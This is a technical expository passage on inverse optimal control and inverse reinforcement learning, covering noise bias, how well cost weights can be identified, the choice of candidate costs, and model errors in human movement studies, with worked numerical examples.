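
The conditions were far better than in any experiment on people. The model of the arm was exact, its movements were optimal, and the candidate terms included all those in the true cost. Because the starting weights were random, some searches may have stopped at a local minimum, which would be a fault of the search and not of the data. Either way, checking only the fit to the movement would not have revealed a problem.

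### Why noise misleads the optimality-residual method

The optimality-residual method fits the optimality conditions directly to the recording. According to *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (2022), it motivated a fair amount of work in robotics and human-motion analysis. In *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022) tested its reliability in simulations at different noise levels. Bečanović and colleagues report that noise of only 0.1 degrees led to large errors in both the weights and the movement.

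Part of the trouble probably comes from differentiation, which amplifies measurement error. Suppose a camera records a joint angle 100 times a second, with an independent error of 0.1 degrees in each reading. Calculating acceleration from three neighbouring readings turns this into an error of about 2,450 degrees per second squared. A smooth 90-degree movement lasting 1.2 seconds has a peak acceleration of about 360, so the error is nearly seven times the peak. The problem is even worse for jerk. Researchers smooth their recordings to reduce these errors, but smoothing also flattens real features of the movement.

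Noise also causes a bias that more data cannot remove. Return to the person whose cost is w(1 − x)² + x² and whose true w is 4, so that the best stop is 0.8. Suppose the recorded stops scatter around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The residual method minimises the sum over trials of

(x − w(1 − x))²

which gives w = average of x(1 − x) divided by average of (1 − x)². Over very many trials the two averages approach 0.16 − 0.01 and 0.04 + 0.01, so the method settles on w = 3. With a standard deviation of 0.2 it settles on 1.5 and predicts a stop at 0.6, where the person hardly ever stops. The bilevel method compares its prediction with the recorded stops themselves, whose average approaches 0.8, so it converges on 4.

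The bias arises because the method treats 1 − x, which multiplies the unknown weight, as exact, even though it contains the same measurement error as everything else. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem.

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that the residual method is inconsistent for convex optimisation problems. Even with unlimited data, its estimates need not converge on the true parameters, nor its predictions on the best available ones. Aswani and colleagues explain that the method measures how far the recorded choice is from optimal, in cost and broken constraints, whereas noise acts directly on the recorded choice. The mismatch is greatest when the best choice lies at the limit of what is allowed.

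In one of their simulations, a decision-maker picks x between −1 and 1 to minimise (θ + u)x, where u is known and varies from trial to trial. The true θ is 1, so the best choice is always −1, the edge of the range. The residual method's average error in θ was 0.87 with 10 observations and 0.82 with 1,000. Over the same increase in observations, a consistent method's error fell from 0.26 to 0.0009. In a similar problem whose solutions more often lay away from the edges of the permitted range, the residual method's error at 1,000 observations was 0.024 and the consistent method's was 0.006.

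Aswani and colleagues also used real thermostat settings chosen by occupants of a building in Berkeley, which they modelled as a compromise between comfort and saving energy. They fitted each method to 1,000 settings and used it to predict 14,500 others. The mean squared error was 2.22 for the residual method and 1.31 for the consistent one.

*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) notes that the residual method has still worked well in practice when the noise was small enough. The same paper describes a further difficulty with limits such as a fully straightened elbow. A noisy recording almost never puts the joint exactly at its limit, so the optimality conditions treat the limit as if it had no influence on the movement. In a simulation in *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018), the weights recovered by residual methods also depended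 heavily on where in the movement the observation began, and uninformative stretches tended to give wrong weights.

Researchers could catch many bad fits simply by putting the recovered weights back into the forward problem and checking whether they reproduce the recorded movement. Weights published without this check deserve little confidence, but Bečanović and colleagues say that researchers who use the residual method rarely run it.

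### Repairs and their limits

The single-level method that Bečanović's group tested avoids the bias because it requires the predicted movement, rather than the noisy recording, to satisfy the optimality conditions. In their simulations, it gave the same results as the bilevel method. It doesn't yet handle inequality constraints such as joint limits, although the researchers argue that people seldom reach those limits in ordinary movements.

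Another solution is to estimate the clean movement and the weights together. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, developed one version for noise of a known type and another for noise whose distribution is unknown. They tested both against the residual method in simulation. For a mass on a spring with true weights of 10, 5 and 7, the typical error in the weights at the lowest noise level fell from 2.78 with the residual method to 0.16.

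The average of the noisy demonstrations from their simulated vehicle was within 0.0006 of the true sequence of commands, so the data were almost perfect, yet the residual method's weights were off by 3.2. The version for unknown noise reduced this error to 0.10. In a model of blood glucose, the error at the lowest noise level fell only from 0.12 to 0.09. Rickenbach and colleagues' proof of consistency does not cover an arm, which is not a linear system. The proof assumes a linear system with quadratic cost terms, linear constraints, noise that averages to zero and a solver that finds the global minimum.

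Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, extend consistency to a broad class of nonlinear systems. Their method first corrects the statistics of the recordings for measurement noise, then solves a convex problem, which has no misleading local minima. The researcher has to know the distribution of the noise. Calibrating a camera can provide the distribution of measurement errors, but the variability of the person's own movements has to come from the model.

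Even a consistent method can be impractical. Aswani and colleagues proved that the fit they recommend is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their most direct algorithm suits problems with at most four or five unknown parameters.

None of these repairs makes similar costs easier to tell apart, because removing the bias centres the estimates on the true weight but doesn't reduce their spread. For the terms that are lowest at 0.80 and 0.82, a typical error of 0.01 in a single trial still gives an unbiased estimate of w a typical error of 0.5. A consistent estimator will eventually reach the right answer with enough data, but for this pair that may take more trials than any participant would complete.

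### Why a good fit is weak evidence for the weights

A fitted cost can predict the behavior accurately even when its weights are wrong. A small prediction error shows only that the fitted weights are among those that predict nearly the same movement, and this set may be very large. For the terms that are lowest at 0.80 and 0.82, every w from 0 to 1 predicts a stop within 0.01 of 0.81, so if the person stops at 0.81 and the measurement error is 0.01, every possible weight fits. For the terms that are lowest at 0.2 and 0.9, an equally good fit confines w to within about 0.014 of its true value.

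In this task, a wrong weight shifts the predicted stop by at most 0.01. But in a new task, the lowest points of the same two terms might move to 0.2 and 0.9. If the true w is 0.5, the person will stop at 0.55, while a researcher who inferred w = 1 from the old task will predict 0.2.

A good fit can still determine some combinations of weights. For example, we can add a third term to the close pair, with equal curvature and its lowest point at 0.2, and require the three weights to add up to 1. If the person stops at exactly 0.5, the third term's weight must be between 0.50 and about 0.516, however the rest is divided between the other two. Similarly, a study of reaching might show how much smoothness matters compared with effort without showing whether the person smooths acceleration or jerk.

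Researchers can check which conclusions their data support by simulating movements from the fitted weights, adding realistic noise and fitting again many times. If the refitted weights vary widely while the movements stay nearly the same, the individual weights mean little. Colombel's group instead applies singular value decomposition to the matrix in the optimality equations to find which combinations of the unknowns the data determine poorly. An even better approach is to choose a task in which the candidate costs predict clearly different movements, as Berret's group did by letting people touch a bar at any height.

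### The same gap in learned rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty, and recent theory makes it precise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that collects reward while keeping its choices as random as it can. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. If θ is the list of true weights and θ̂ the list of estimated ones, then with enough demonstrations the difference between the agent's behavior and the predicted behavior is, up to constant factors,

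(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ)

where the matrix H describes how sharply the misfit rises as the weights move away from their best values. In a direction where H is zero, changing the weights has no effect on behavior, so the rewards are exactly equivalent. In a direction where H is small, the weights can be far off while the behavior matches closely. If H is 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another, an error 100 times as large in the second direction has the same effect on behavior, and it takes about 10,000 times as many demonstrations to estimate both equally well.

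A better algorithm cannot solve this problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the agent's actions have predictable effects and the model of the agent is correct, no method can learn faster than theirs by more than a logarithmic factor.

*Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026) studies large populations of agents who respond to one another's average behavior. In one simulation, the recovered cost had a relatively large error in the weights on the agents' commands, yet it produced trajectories indistinguishable from the originals. The method looks for any cost consistent with the data, so much of the error may arise because different costs produce exactly the same behavior. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) leaves the question of a unique cost to future research. It guarantees that, as data accumulate,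 its method returns a cost for which the observed behavior is optimal.

The usual tests in AI would often miss the difference between similar costs. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) presents results on "reward recovery" in four simulated tasks. In a maze and a kitchen, the researchers measured how well an agent performed using the learned reward. In two harder manipulation tasks, they checked whether the reward could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. These are sensible tests of whether a reward is useful for a task, but two rewards with quite different weights could pass them.

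## Choosing the candidate costs in advance

Even with unlimited, noiseless recordings, a researcher can recover the true cost only if it is among the candidates. A fitting program returns the best-fitting weights for whatever terms the researcher supplies, whether or not the person minimises any of them. If someone moves to avoid shoulder pain and no candidate represents pain, its effect will show up in the weights on smoothness, torque or energy.

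### The main families of movement cost

Most candidates come from earlier theories of movement, and Wochner, Driess and colleagues (2020), in *Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics*, give formulas for the common ones. For a single joint with angle q, velocity v and torque τ, the main families are:

- Smoothness: ∫ (dᵏq/dtᵏ)² dt, where k = 2 penalises acceleration and k = 3 penalises jerk. The same formula works for the position of the hand.
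- Torque: ∫ τ² dt, or ∫ (dτ/dt)² dt if the person avoids changes in torque.
- Mechanical work: ∫ |vτ| dt. The absolute value is there because muscles use energy to brake a limb as well as to speed it up.
- Neural effort: u₁² + u₂² + …, where uᵢ is the stimulation of muscle i.

A further candidate, the geodesic cost, penalises the kinetic energy of the whole arm.

Researchers tend to pick terms that they can interpret. According to *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement*, they rarely use derivatives above jerk, because the physical meaning is less evident. Berret and colleagues left polynomials off their list, although adding them could have improved the fit, because nobody could have said what the resulting cost meant. Choosing interpretable terms is sensible for a scientist, but the nervous system may be minimising a quantity that has no simple name.

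Researchers also reuse lists of candidate costs from earlier studies, as Bečanović and colleagues did with the five terms from Berret's group. Tomasi and Artoni, in *Identification of Motor Control Objectives in Human Locomotion*, reused the five costs of an earlier walking study to make comparison easier. Agreement between studies that share a list is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of them could have found a cost that the list leaves out.

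### Why Berret's group used a bar

In most reaching experiments, people reach for a point. When the reach is in a horizontal plane, minimising hand jerk, minimising torque change and minimising endpoint variability all predict nearly straight paths and bell-shaped speed curves. Wochner's group simulated reaches to a point with their own set of costs, and almost all of those costs predicted the same two features.

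A point target fixes where the hand ends up, so the candidate costs can differ only in the route and timing they predict. With a vertical bar, the person also chooses the hand's final height, and the costs predict different heights too. Berret and colleagues first checked this in simulation, where the paths predicted by hand jerk and torque change differed more for a bar than for a point. In the experiment, the bar was 2.5 metres tall so that seated participants could not see its ends without moving their head or trunk. Depending on the starting posture, the hand travelled about 30 to 70 centimetres, sometimes upward and sometimes downward.

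As intended, the eight candidates predicted very different movements when each was used alone. Predictions of the height that people touched were off by about 5 centimetres on average for joint smoothness, 11 for mechanical work and 23 for neural effort.

In the bilevel fits, the mixture of mechanical work and joint acceleration was essentially the best cost for 15 of the 20 participants. Averaged over participants, mechanical work made up about 40 percent of the total cost of the fitted movements, and joint smoothness (acceleration and jerk together) made up about 35 percent. Hand jerk, torque and the geodesic cost each contributed about 8 percent and appeared in only some participants' fits. Torque change and neural effort contributed almost nothing.

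The fitting error, which combined errors in hand position and path curvature, ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 centimetres and averaged 3.6. Two participants whose fitted costs included no mechanical work had errors of 6.1 and 6.2 centimetres. They were the two who had scattered their touches widely over the bar, and Berret's group took this as a sign that the method can detect people who are not minimising the usual cost. But a third participant had the largest error, so a poor fit alone would not have singled out these two.

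To see why the mixture did better than either cost alone, the researchers modelled everyone with the same cost, weighting work ten times as heavily as joint acceleration. This mixture missed the touched height by about 8 centimetres, which is worse than joint smoothness alone, but it better predicted the shape of the path. From two of the starting postures, people's fingers followed a slightly concave path. Joint smoothness predicted a strongly convex path and mechanical work predicted one that was too concave, while the mixture came close to what people did. However, the ten-to-one ratio came from fits to the same recordings, so this comparison favours the mixture somewhat.

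Berret and colleagues acknowledge that they had no proof that the best weights were unique. They also say that their list left out theories in which noise in the nervous system shapes the plan, costs that require a detailed model of opposing muscles, and accounts of movement that don't involve optimal control, because none of these fitted their mathematical framework. They concede that a theory in which the brain may combine any costs, depending on the task, could explain almost every result and might be impossible to falsify.

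### Weights and contributions

The 40 and 35 percent are contributions, which are different from weights. The contribution of candidate i is

wᵢCᵢ / (w₁C₁ + … + wₙCₙ)

with every cost evaluated at the best movement. In the fit for Berret's most typical participant, the geodesic cost had the second-largest weight but contributed less than 1 percent of the total. Mechanical work contributed 58 percent and joint acceleration 28 percent.

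A weight depends on the units of its cost. Suppose a researcher measures the hand's distance in metres and finds that accuracy has four times the weight of effort. If the researcher measures the distance in the effort term in centimetres instead, x² becomes 10,000 times larger, so effort's weight must become 10,000 times smaller. The ratio of the weights changes from 4 to 40,000, although the person has not changed.

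Contributions don't depend on units, but they can be just as misleading. For the hand that stops at 0.8, the weights are 4 on accuracy and 1 on effort. The accuracy term is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 and the effort term is 0.64, so effort makes up 80 percent of the total. A researcher might conclude from the weights that this person cares mostly about accuracy, or from the contributions that they care mostly about saving effort.

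A term can also make up much of the total cost without influencing the movement. Even if the net work of lifting the cup to its shelf is 90 percent of that cost, it has no effect on which path is best.

Contributions also vary with the task. Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016), in *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, asked ten people to point to a horizontal surface at three speeds, with and without a load on the forearm. They fitted a mixture of joint jerk, mechanical work and torque change. Jerk contributed 67 percent on average, but its share fell when people moved faster or carried the load, even with the mixture's weights held fixed. Reading a contribution as a lasting preference is therefore risky, because it describes a particular movement.

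### Two kinds of effort that fit equally well

In the small example, the researcher assumed that effort grows with the square of the distance moved. Suppose it grows in proportion to the distance instead, so that the person minimises

w(1 − x)² + s|x|

where s is the weight on this linear effort. For a positive x, the slope is −2w(1 − x) + s, which is zero at x = 1 − s/(2w). A stop at 0.8 gives s/w = 0.4. The squared cost with w/r = 4 also predicts a stop at exactly 0.8, so the recording cannot show which kind of effort the person is minimising.

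Any effort cost E(x) whose slope at 0.8 equals 0.4w satisfies the condition for an optimum there. The researcher can infer only the slope at that point from one stop, and the rest of the curve depends on which candidates the researcher chose.

A second target can distinguish squared effort from linear effort. If the target is at distance D, a person with squared effort stops at 0.8D and a person with linear effort stops at D − 0.2. When the target moves from 1 to 2, they stop at 1.6 and 1.8, respectively. When the target is at 0.1, the person with squared effort moves 0.08 and the person with linear effort doesn't move.

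The second person doesn't move because |x| has a kink at zero, where the slope of the cost jumps from −s to s. This makes staying still the best choice for a range of near targets. Mechanical work has the same kind of kink where the torque is zero. In *The Inactivation Principle*, Berret and co-workers proved that if people minimise a cost of this kind, the opposing muscles at a joint should both fall silent briefly near peak speed, provided the movement is fast enough. They also proved that a cost without such a kink cannot produce these silences. They recorded the electrical activity of people's muscles during fast vertical arm movements and found brief silent periods in opposing muscles.

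This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because no weighted combination of smooth costs would predict the silence. It doesn't single out mechanical work, though, since other costs with a kink at zero torque would predict silence too.

Suppose now that the person's effort cost is actually linear, so they stop at 0.8 and 1.8 for targets at 1 and 2, but the researcher has listed only squared effort. Fitting both targets together still gives a w/r of about 7.3 and predicts stops at 0.88 and 1.76, both within 0.08 of the actual ones. Fitted separately, the near target gives w/r = 4 and the far one gives w/r = 9. The researcher might conclude that people care more about accuracy when a target is farther away, although this person's cost is the same for both. Weights that change between conditions may therefore be a sign that the list of candidate costs is missing one.

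### A different list for the same reaches

In 2026, Mehrdad and colleagues refitted recordings of 15 people from the bar experiment, using seven candidates. They left out neural effort and both kinds of jerk, and added hand velocity and joint velocity. Joint acceleration mattered again, and this time it dominated. Torque change, which had contributed almost nothing in the original analysis, made a small contribution in the middle of the reach. Mechanical work had little influence.

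The new list is only one possible reason for the different result. Mehrdad's group also used a different fitting method, fitted joint velocities as well as positions, and let the weights change during the movement, with a new set for every two time samples. When they fitted each person and posture separately, the average error in the joint angles was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 degrees for Berret's fixed weights. They argue that with errors as large as 15 degrees, many mixtures fit equally badly, so the data may not show whether people minimise mechanical work.

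So many extra weights would probably reduce the error even if the list were wrong. Better evidence comes from a single schedule of weights that Mehrdad's group fitted to all 15 people and all five postures. It reduced the error from 16.2 to 7.8 degrees for one posture, but only from 20.2 to 18.0 degrees for another. The researchers conclude that the nervous system shifts its priorities during a reach. The example with linear effort suggests that the changing weights may instead be compensating for a term missing from the list.

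Whether a candidate cost seems necessary also depends on which features of the movement the researcher tries to explain. Vu and colleagues compared their mixture of three costs with joint jerk alone, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. For the hand's final position, the mixture scored 26.6 and jerk alone 27.0, so the two extra costs barely improved the score. But people also use the torque that one joint's motion exerts on another, and for a measure of how much this torque helped the movement, the mixture scored much better, at −15.2 compared with 6.7 for jerk alone.

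Wochner and colleagues found something similar when they replaced Berret's torque-driven arm with a simulated arm with six muscles. They started it from one posture and chose the weights in advance instead of fitting them. A mixture of mechanical work and joint jerk came closest to people's actual paths but got the hand's speed wrong. Adding neural effort, which had contributed almost nothing in Berret's fits, produced a realistic bell-shaped speed curve with a peak of 0.85 metres per second.

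Motor researchers still haven't agreed on a list of candidate costs. Almani and colleagues say it remains a challenge to design one cost function that explains many kinds of movement and is built from measurable quantities that plausibly matter to the nervous system.

### Rejecting a whole list

If a fit is poor, the researcher needs to know whether better weights exist or whether the list of candidate costs is inadequate. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues devised a test for this in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*. It measures the distance from the recording to the nearest movement that would be best under some weighting of the candidates. If that distance is large, no weighting will reproduce the recording and the researcher should change the list.

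The person with linear effort was recorded stopping at 0.8 and 1.8. With squared effort on the list, every weighting predicts stops at k and 2k, where k lies between 0 and 1. The nearest such pair is 0.88 and 1.76, which is √(0.08² + 0.04²), or about 0.09, from the recording. The list fails the test if the measurement error is about 0.01, but passes if the error is 0.1.

With real movements the distance is hard to compute, because a search over weights can get stuck at a local minimum and make the list of candidate costs look worse than it is. The researchers therefore also calculate a lower bound by solving an easier version of the problem. This version permits extra solutions, so its smallest distance can't be larger than the true one. If even this lower bound is greater than the tolerated error, no weighting of the listed costs can fit the movement closely enough.

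In one demonstration, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues used five quadratic costs and 100 noisy versions of a decision described by two numbers. The true distance averaged 4.09, as did the distance found by a bilevel search, and the lower bound averaged 3.78. The optimality-residual method's solutions had an average distance of 6.98, so a researcher relying on it would have overstated how bad the list of candidate costs was. The demonstrations were all small artificial problems. The lower bound requires quadratic costs and linear constraints, and the researchers say that complex mechanical systems will need an extended version.

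A small distance is much weaker evidence than a large one. With only one target, at position 1, squared effort can explain any stop between 0 and 1, so the list would pass the test whatever kind of effort the person was minimising. Adding candidates can never increase the distance, because the fit can always give them zero weight, so a long enough list may pass because it can explain almost anything. A small distance also doesn't identify a unique set of weights.

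A large distance may also come from something other than the list of candidate costs, such as a wrong model of the body. Tomasi and Artoni checked for this in their study of one healthy woman's walking. Before fitting any costs, they made their simulated body follow the recordings. It followed them closely, so the model was able to walk as she did.

Tomasi and Artoni then fitted five candidate costs: muscle activation, arm effort, metabolic energy, joint acceleration and ligament strain. The fitted walk captured the main features of their subject's walk but missed some of the knee bending as the foot takes the body's weight, and the pelvic tilt. People use these movements to absorb shock, so Tomasi and Artoni suggest adding a cost for the load on the knee and hip. They are more cautious about the weak push-off at the ankle, because the model's lack of a toe joint could have caused it.

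Their study also questions the rule for combining the candidates. Nearly everyone adds up weighted costs, but a weighted sum can make some sensible compromises impossible. Imagine three ways of walking, with these costs for energy and jolting:

- walk A: 0 and 1
- walk B: 1 and 0
- walk C: 0.6 and 0.6

If the two weights add up to 1, C's weighted sum is always 0.6, while at least one of A and B has a weighted sum of 0.5 or less, so no weighted sum can explain why a person chooses C. But if the person minimises the larger of the two weighted costs, equal weights give 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so C is the best choice.

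Tomasi and Artoni tried both rules on the same recordings. Minimising the largest weighted cost reduced their measure of misfit from 0.335 to 0.163, although the two predicted walks looked much alike. The weight on arm effort was about 1 percent under the first rule and 24 percent under the second. The estimate of how much this woman minds moving her arms therefore depends heavily on a rule that most studies adopt without discussion.

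### Reward features and omitted objectives in AI

The features in a model like Abbeel and Ng's can leave things out, just as a list of candidate costs can. Suppose the features are speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane, and the driver slows down near schools because of the children. Since no feature refers to children, the inferred reward will represent some of this caution as a dislike of speed. It may then predict that the driver will go slowly on an empty motorway.

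Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a robot considers two possible rewards, and the person's behavior has a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.00001 under the second. If the robot initially thought the two rewards equally likely, it will now be 99 percent confident in the first, although both predicted the behavior very badly. The probabilities of the rewards on the list have to add up to 1, so a reward that predicts badly still gets nearly all of the confidence if the others predict much worse.

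*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that a robot should also estimate how well any reward on its list explains what the person is doing. If none explains it well, the robot should learn less from that behavior. The researchers demonstrated the method on a robot arm with seven joints, which learned from demonstrations and from people pushing it while it worked. The method serves the same purpose as the distance test, but the robot can use it during the task. It can prevent the robot from confidently drawing a wrong conclusion, but someone still has to work out what the list is missing.

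Researchers can avoid listing features by training a neural network to compute the reward from a description of the situation. This removes the risk that the list is too narrow, but it makes the reward harder to identify. Tomasi and Artoni say they kept to named costs because such flexible functions are no longer interpretable and often need regularization, which adds terms that make the fit prefer some functions over others.

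The hand that stops at 0.8 shows why regularization matters. If a network can represent any effort cost, the recording determines only the slope of that cost at 0.8. Recordings with targets at many distances would reveal the slope at each place where the hand stopped, provided the researcher is right that the cost of missing the target is the squared distance from it. Beyond the farthest stop, the regularization and the network's design would determine the shape of the cost curve. A flexible enough network could even learn a reward that only restates the behavior, like the cost (u + x + v)² for the mass on a line.

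A network can also leave out what a person cares about, because it can use only the information it receives. If the description of the road doesn't include the school or the children, training can't produce a reward that depends on them.

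## Errors about the body, the task or beliefs that look like preferences

A researcher can list the right candidate costs and still infer the wrong weights. If the model of the body or the task is wrong, the fitted weights will compensate for the error, and they will look like the person's preferences. This can happen if the researcher has the wrong dynamics, leaves out a constraint, or ignores noise in the person's senses and muscles. It can also happen if the researcher understands the dynamics but the person doesn't.

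### Wrong dynamics

In the small example, the person has so far moved the hand directly. Suppose instead that they send a command u, which moves the hand a distance x = bu, and that effort grows with the square of the command. The person then minimises

w(1 − x)² + r u²

Since u is x/b, the effort term equals (r/b²)x², and a hand that stops at x implies

w/r = x / (b²(1 − x))

If the hand stops at 0.8 and b is 1, the ratio is 4, as before. If b is 0.5, the same distance takes twice the command and four times the effort, so the ratio is 16. Someone with a weak arm has to care more about accuracy to reach as far as someone with a strong arm. A researcher who uses the same b for both people will conclude that they have the same preferences.

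Recording more positions doesn't help. If the target moves to a distance D, both people stop at 0.8D, because the positions depend on w, r and b only through wb²/r. The researcher also has to measure the command, which gives b directly. This is difficult with a real arm, because the calculated torques are only as accurate as the estimates of the limb's mass.

Only a large error in b would change the inferred ratio from 4 to 16. A researcher who sets b to 0.9 when it is really 1 will infer a ratio of 4.9. The same 10 percent error in the target has a larger effect. If the researcher places the target at 0.9 when it is really at 1, the inferred ratio doubles to 0.8/(0.9 − 0.8), or 8, because the inference depends on the small gap between hand and target.

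### A simulated walker with known errors

Rebula and colleagues tested errors of about this size in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*. Their simulated walker had a torso, two thighs and two shanks. It moved in a vertical plane, and each foot touched the ground at a single point. Its cost function was a weighted sum of squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the squared rate of change of both torques. They computed the best step for equal weights and for three other sets of weights, each emphasising one term.

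They tried to recover each set of weights from a single step. Their method generates random steps near the recorded one, adjusts them to obey the model, and looks for weights that give the recorded step a lower cost than all the others. It then computes the best step for those weights, adds it to the comparison set and repeats the search, up to 25 times. It returns the weights whose best step was closest to the recording.

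With the correct model, the average error in the weights was below 1 percent, both at the original speed and at a faster walk. The researchers then introduced one error at a time:

- random noise in the recording, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of each signal's range
- 10 percent too much mass in each leg segment of the model, with the torso made lighter to keep the total the same
- a model that had to walk 10 percent faster than the recorded walker
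- three irrelevant candidate costs, for the angle of the torso, the height of the swinging foot, and the difference between the step length and a preset value

The method still identified the term with the largest weight when the mass or speed was wrong. Of the four errors, noise changed the weights least, although it produced the largest mismatch between the fitted and recorded steps. Rebula and colleagues suggest that their method tolerates noise because it works with steps that obey the model, which smooths the recording.

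The irrelevant costs caused the most serious errors. They received substantial weight only when the true weights were equal. In that case, the fitted step still matched the recording about as well as the step fitted with the correct model at the faster speed, so the good fit did not show that the weights were right.

This is good evidence that the inference can work even with a slightly wrong model of the body. In this simulation, the list of candidate costs mattered more than a 10 percent error in leg mass or speed. However, identifying the largest of three weights is easier than measuring all three accurately, and both the true model and the wrong one left out ankles and muscles. A model of a real person has many errors at once, and some of them are missing parts rather than slightly wrong numbers. Rebula's group recommends testing each model separately for each behavior.

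### Constraints mistaken for preferences

Rebula and colleagues also warn about an error they did not simulate. If the model leaves out a constraint the person has to obey, the constraint's effect may look like a preference in the fit.

Suppose that b is 1 and w/r is 9, so the person would like to stop at 0.9, but their arm can only reach 0.8. They stop there, and a researcher who doesn't know about the limit infers a ratio of 4. Adding the limit to the model corrects this error, but the recording then fits every ratio of 4 or more equally well. To narrow the range, the researcher needs a movement that the limit doesn't affect. If the target is at 0.5, for example, this person will stop at 0.45, which gives the correct ratio of 9.

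The opposite mistake is to assume a limit that doesn't exist. If the person could have reached farther but chose not to, a researcher who believes 0.8 is the limit can't rule out that the person cares enormously about accuracy.

In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2019) infer a movement's cost function and constraints together. Their method takes the most extreme values in the recording as candidate limits, then fits the cost function's weights along with a KKT multiplier for each limit. If a multiplier is zero, the movement would have been the same without that limit, so the researcher can drop it.

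They first tried this on a simulated pendulum with a motor that could exert at most 5 newton metres. During the first 0.96 seconds, the limit affected the movement, and leaving it out of the model produced the wrong weights. In later stretches the limit had no effect, and the weights came out almost right without it. When the model included candidate limits, the weights were close to the true ones throughout. The method did not detect the motor's equal limit in the other direction, because the recorded torque never reached it.

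Menner and colleagues then asked three people to move one end of a hinged wooden linkage. A robot repeatedly disturbed the linkage, and the person had to bring two of its joints back to set angles. Each person did this 15 times, and the researchers predicted each movement using a model fitted to that person's other 14. Including constraints reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.78 degrees for one person, from 3.26 to 2.45 for another and from 1.87 to 1.56 for the third. The fitted weights stayed fairly close to those from the model without constraints, so for these people, leaving out the constraints harmed the predictions more than it distorted the apparent preferences.

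Most of the constraints concerned the shoulder, and it is hard to know whether they were real limits. The candidate constraints come from the extremes of each person's observed movements, so a strong dislike of raising the shoulder could look like an inability to raise it. Rebula and colleagues propose fitting models with different combinations of constraints to several experiments and checking which combination gives the most consistent weights.

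### Noise that changes the best movement

Measurement noise affects only the recording, but noise in a person's senses and muscles also changes which movement is best, because the person has to allow for it. The variability of a movement grows with the size of the motor command, so a forceful movement is less precise than a gentle one.

Suppose that b is 1 and a command u moves the hand a distance u on average, with a standard deviation of cu. The person's average cost is then

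w(1 − u)² + w c² u² + r u²

The middle term comes from the noise, but it has the same form as the effort term. If the hand stops at 0.8 on average, r/w must equal 0.25 − c², so w/r is 4.8 when c = 0.2, and r is zero when c = 0.5. In the second case, the person doesn't mind effort and moves gently only to avoid large errors. A researcher who ignores the noise will still infer the usual ratio of 4 and conclude that the person is saving effort.

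The difference shows in the scatter of the stops, which have a standard deviation of 0.16 if c is 0.2 and 0.4 if c is 0.5. Researchers who average each person's movements before fitting a cost function discard this information.

In 2021, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, introduced a method that uses it. They assume that the person never knows exactly where their hand is and acts on an estimate, which the researcher can't observe. The method has five steps:

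1. Choose trial values for the unknown weights.
2. Compute how a person with those weights would best estimate the position and speed of their hand, and how they would act on the estimate.
3. At each instant, use the recording so far to calculate what the person probably believes.
4. Calculate how probable the next recorded position is, given that belief.
5. Multiply these probabilities over the whole recording, and adjust the weights until the product is as large as possible.

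They tested it on simulated single-joint reaches, with separate cost weights for the commands, the final velocity and the final acceleration. The typical error in the logarithm of a weight was 0.027, but it rose to 1.766 when they left out the noise that grows with the command. In natural logarithms, these errors correspond to being wrong by about 3 percent and by a factor of nearly 6. Giving this simpler method the correct average amount of noise reduced its error only to 0.702, so the way noise varies with the command matters as well as the amount.

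Schultheis and colleagues supplied the correct dynamics and noise and fitted only the weights. They argue that motor researchers often know the dynamics and noise quite well but usually understand the cost least. When they fitted the model to a rhesus monkey's reaches, movements simulated from the fitted weights looked much like the real ones. Because nobody knows the monkey's true weights, this comparison tests only the fit.

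Two years later, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues extended the approach to non-linear systems, such as an arm with two joints, in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*. Their method fits the noise and the costs together, and approximates the dynamics as linear close to the recorded movement. In simulated reaches, its median error in the two cost weights and two noise levels was 11 percent. The median error was 93 percent for a comparison method that assumed that the person saw everything perfectly and that all variability came from random choices.

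In their most instructive simulation, a person moves around a room that is bright in one place and dark elsewhere. The person has to finish at a target in the dark but can judge their position accurately only near the light. The best plan is to go to the light, find out where they are and then head for the target. An observer might wrongly conclude from this detour that the person likes the light.

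Straub and colleagues simulated 100 of these trips by a person with no preference for light. Their method estimated a preference close to zero and roughly the right amount of uncertainty in the dark. The comparison method also found the target, but it attributed the detour to a preference for being in the bright part of the room. People often take detours to gather information, and any method that assumes they already know everything relevant will tend to mistake those detours for preferences.

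The new method had an advantage in these tests because the simulated people followed the kind of model it fits. The researchers expect it to be inaccurate when a belief has several peaks, as when someone thinks they could be in either of two rooms. They also doubt that it will work with many unknowns.

### When the person is mistaken

A researcher can model the body perfectly and still go wrong if the person has false beliefs about it. Suppose that b is really 1, but the person plans as though it were 0.5. They choose the command that minimises

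w(1 − 0.5u)² + r u²

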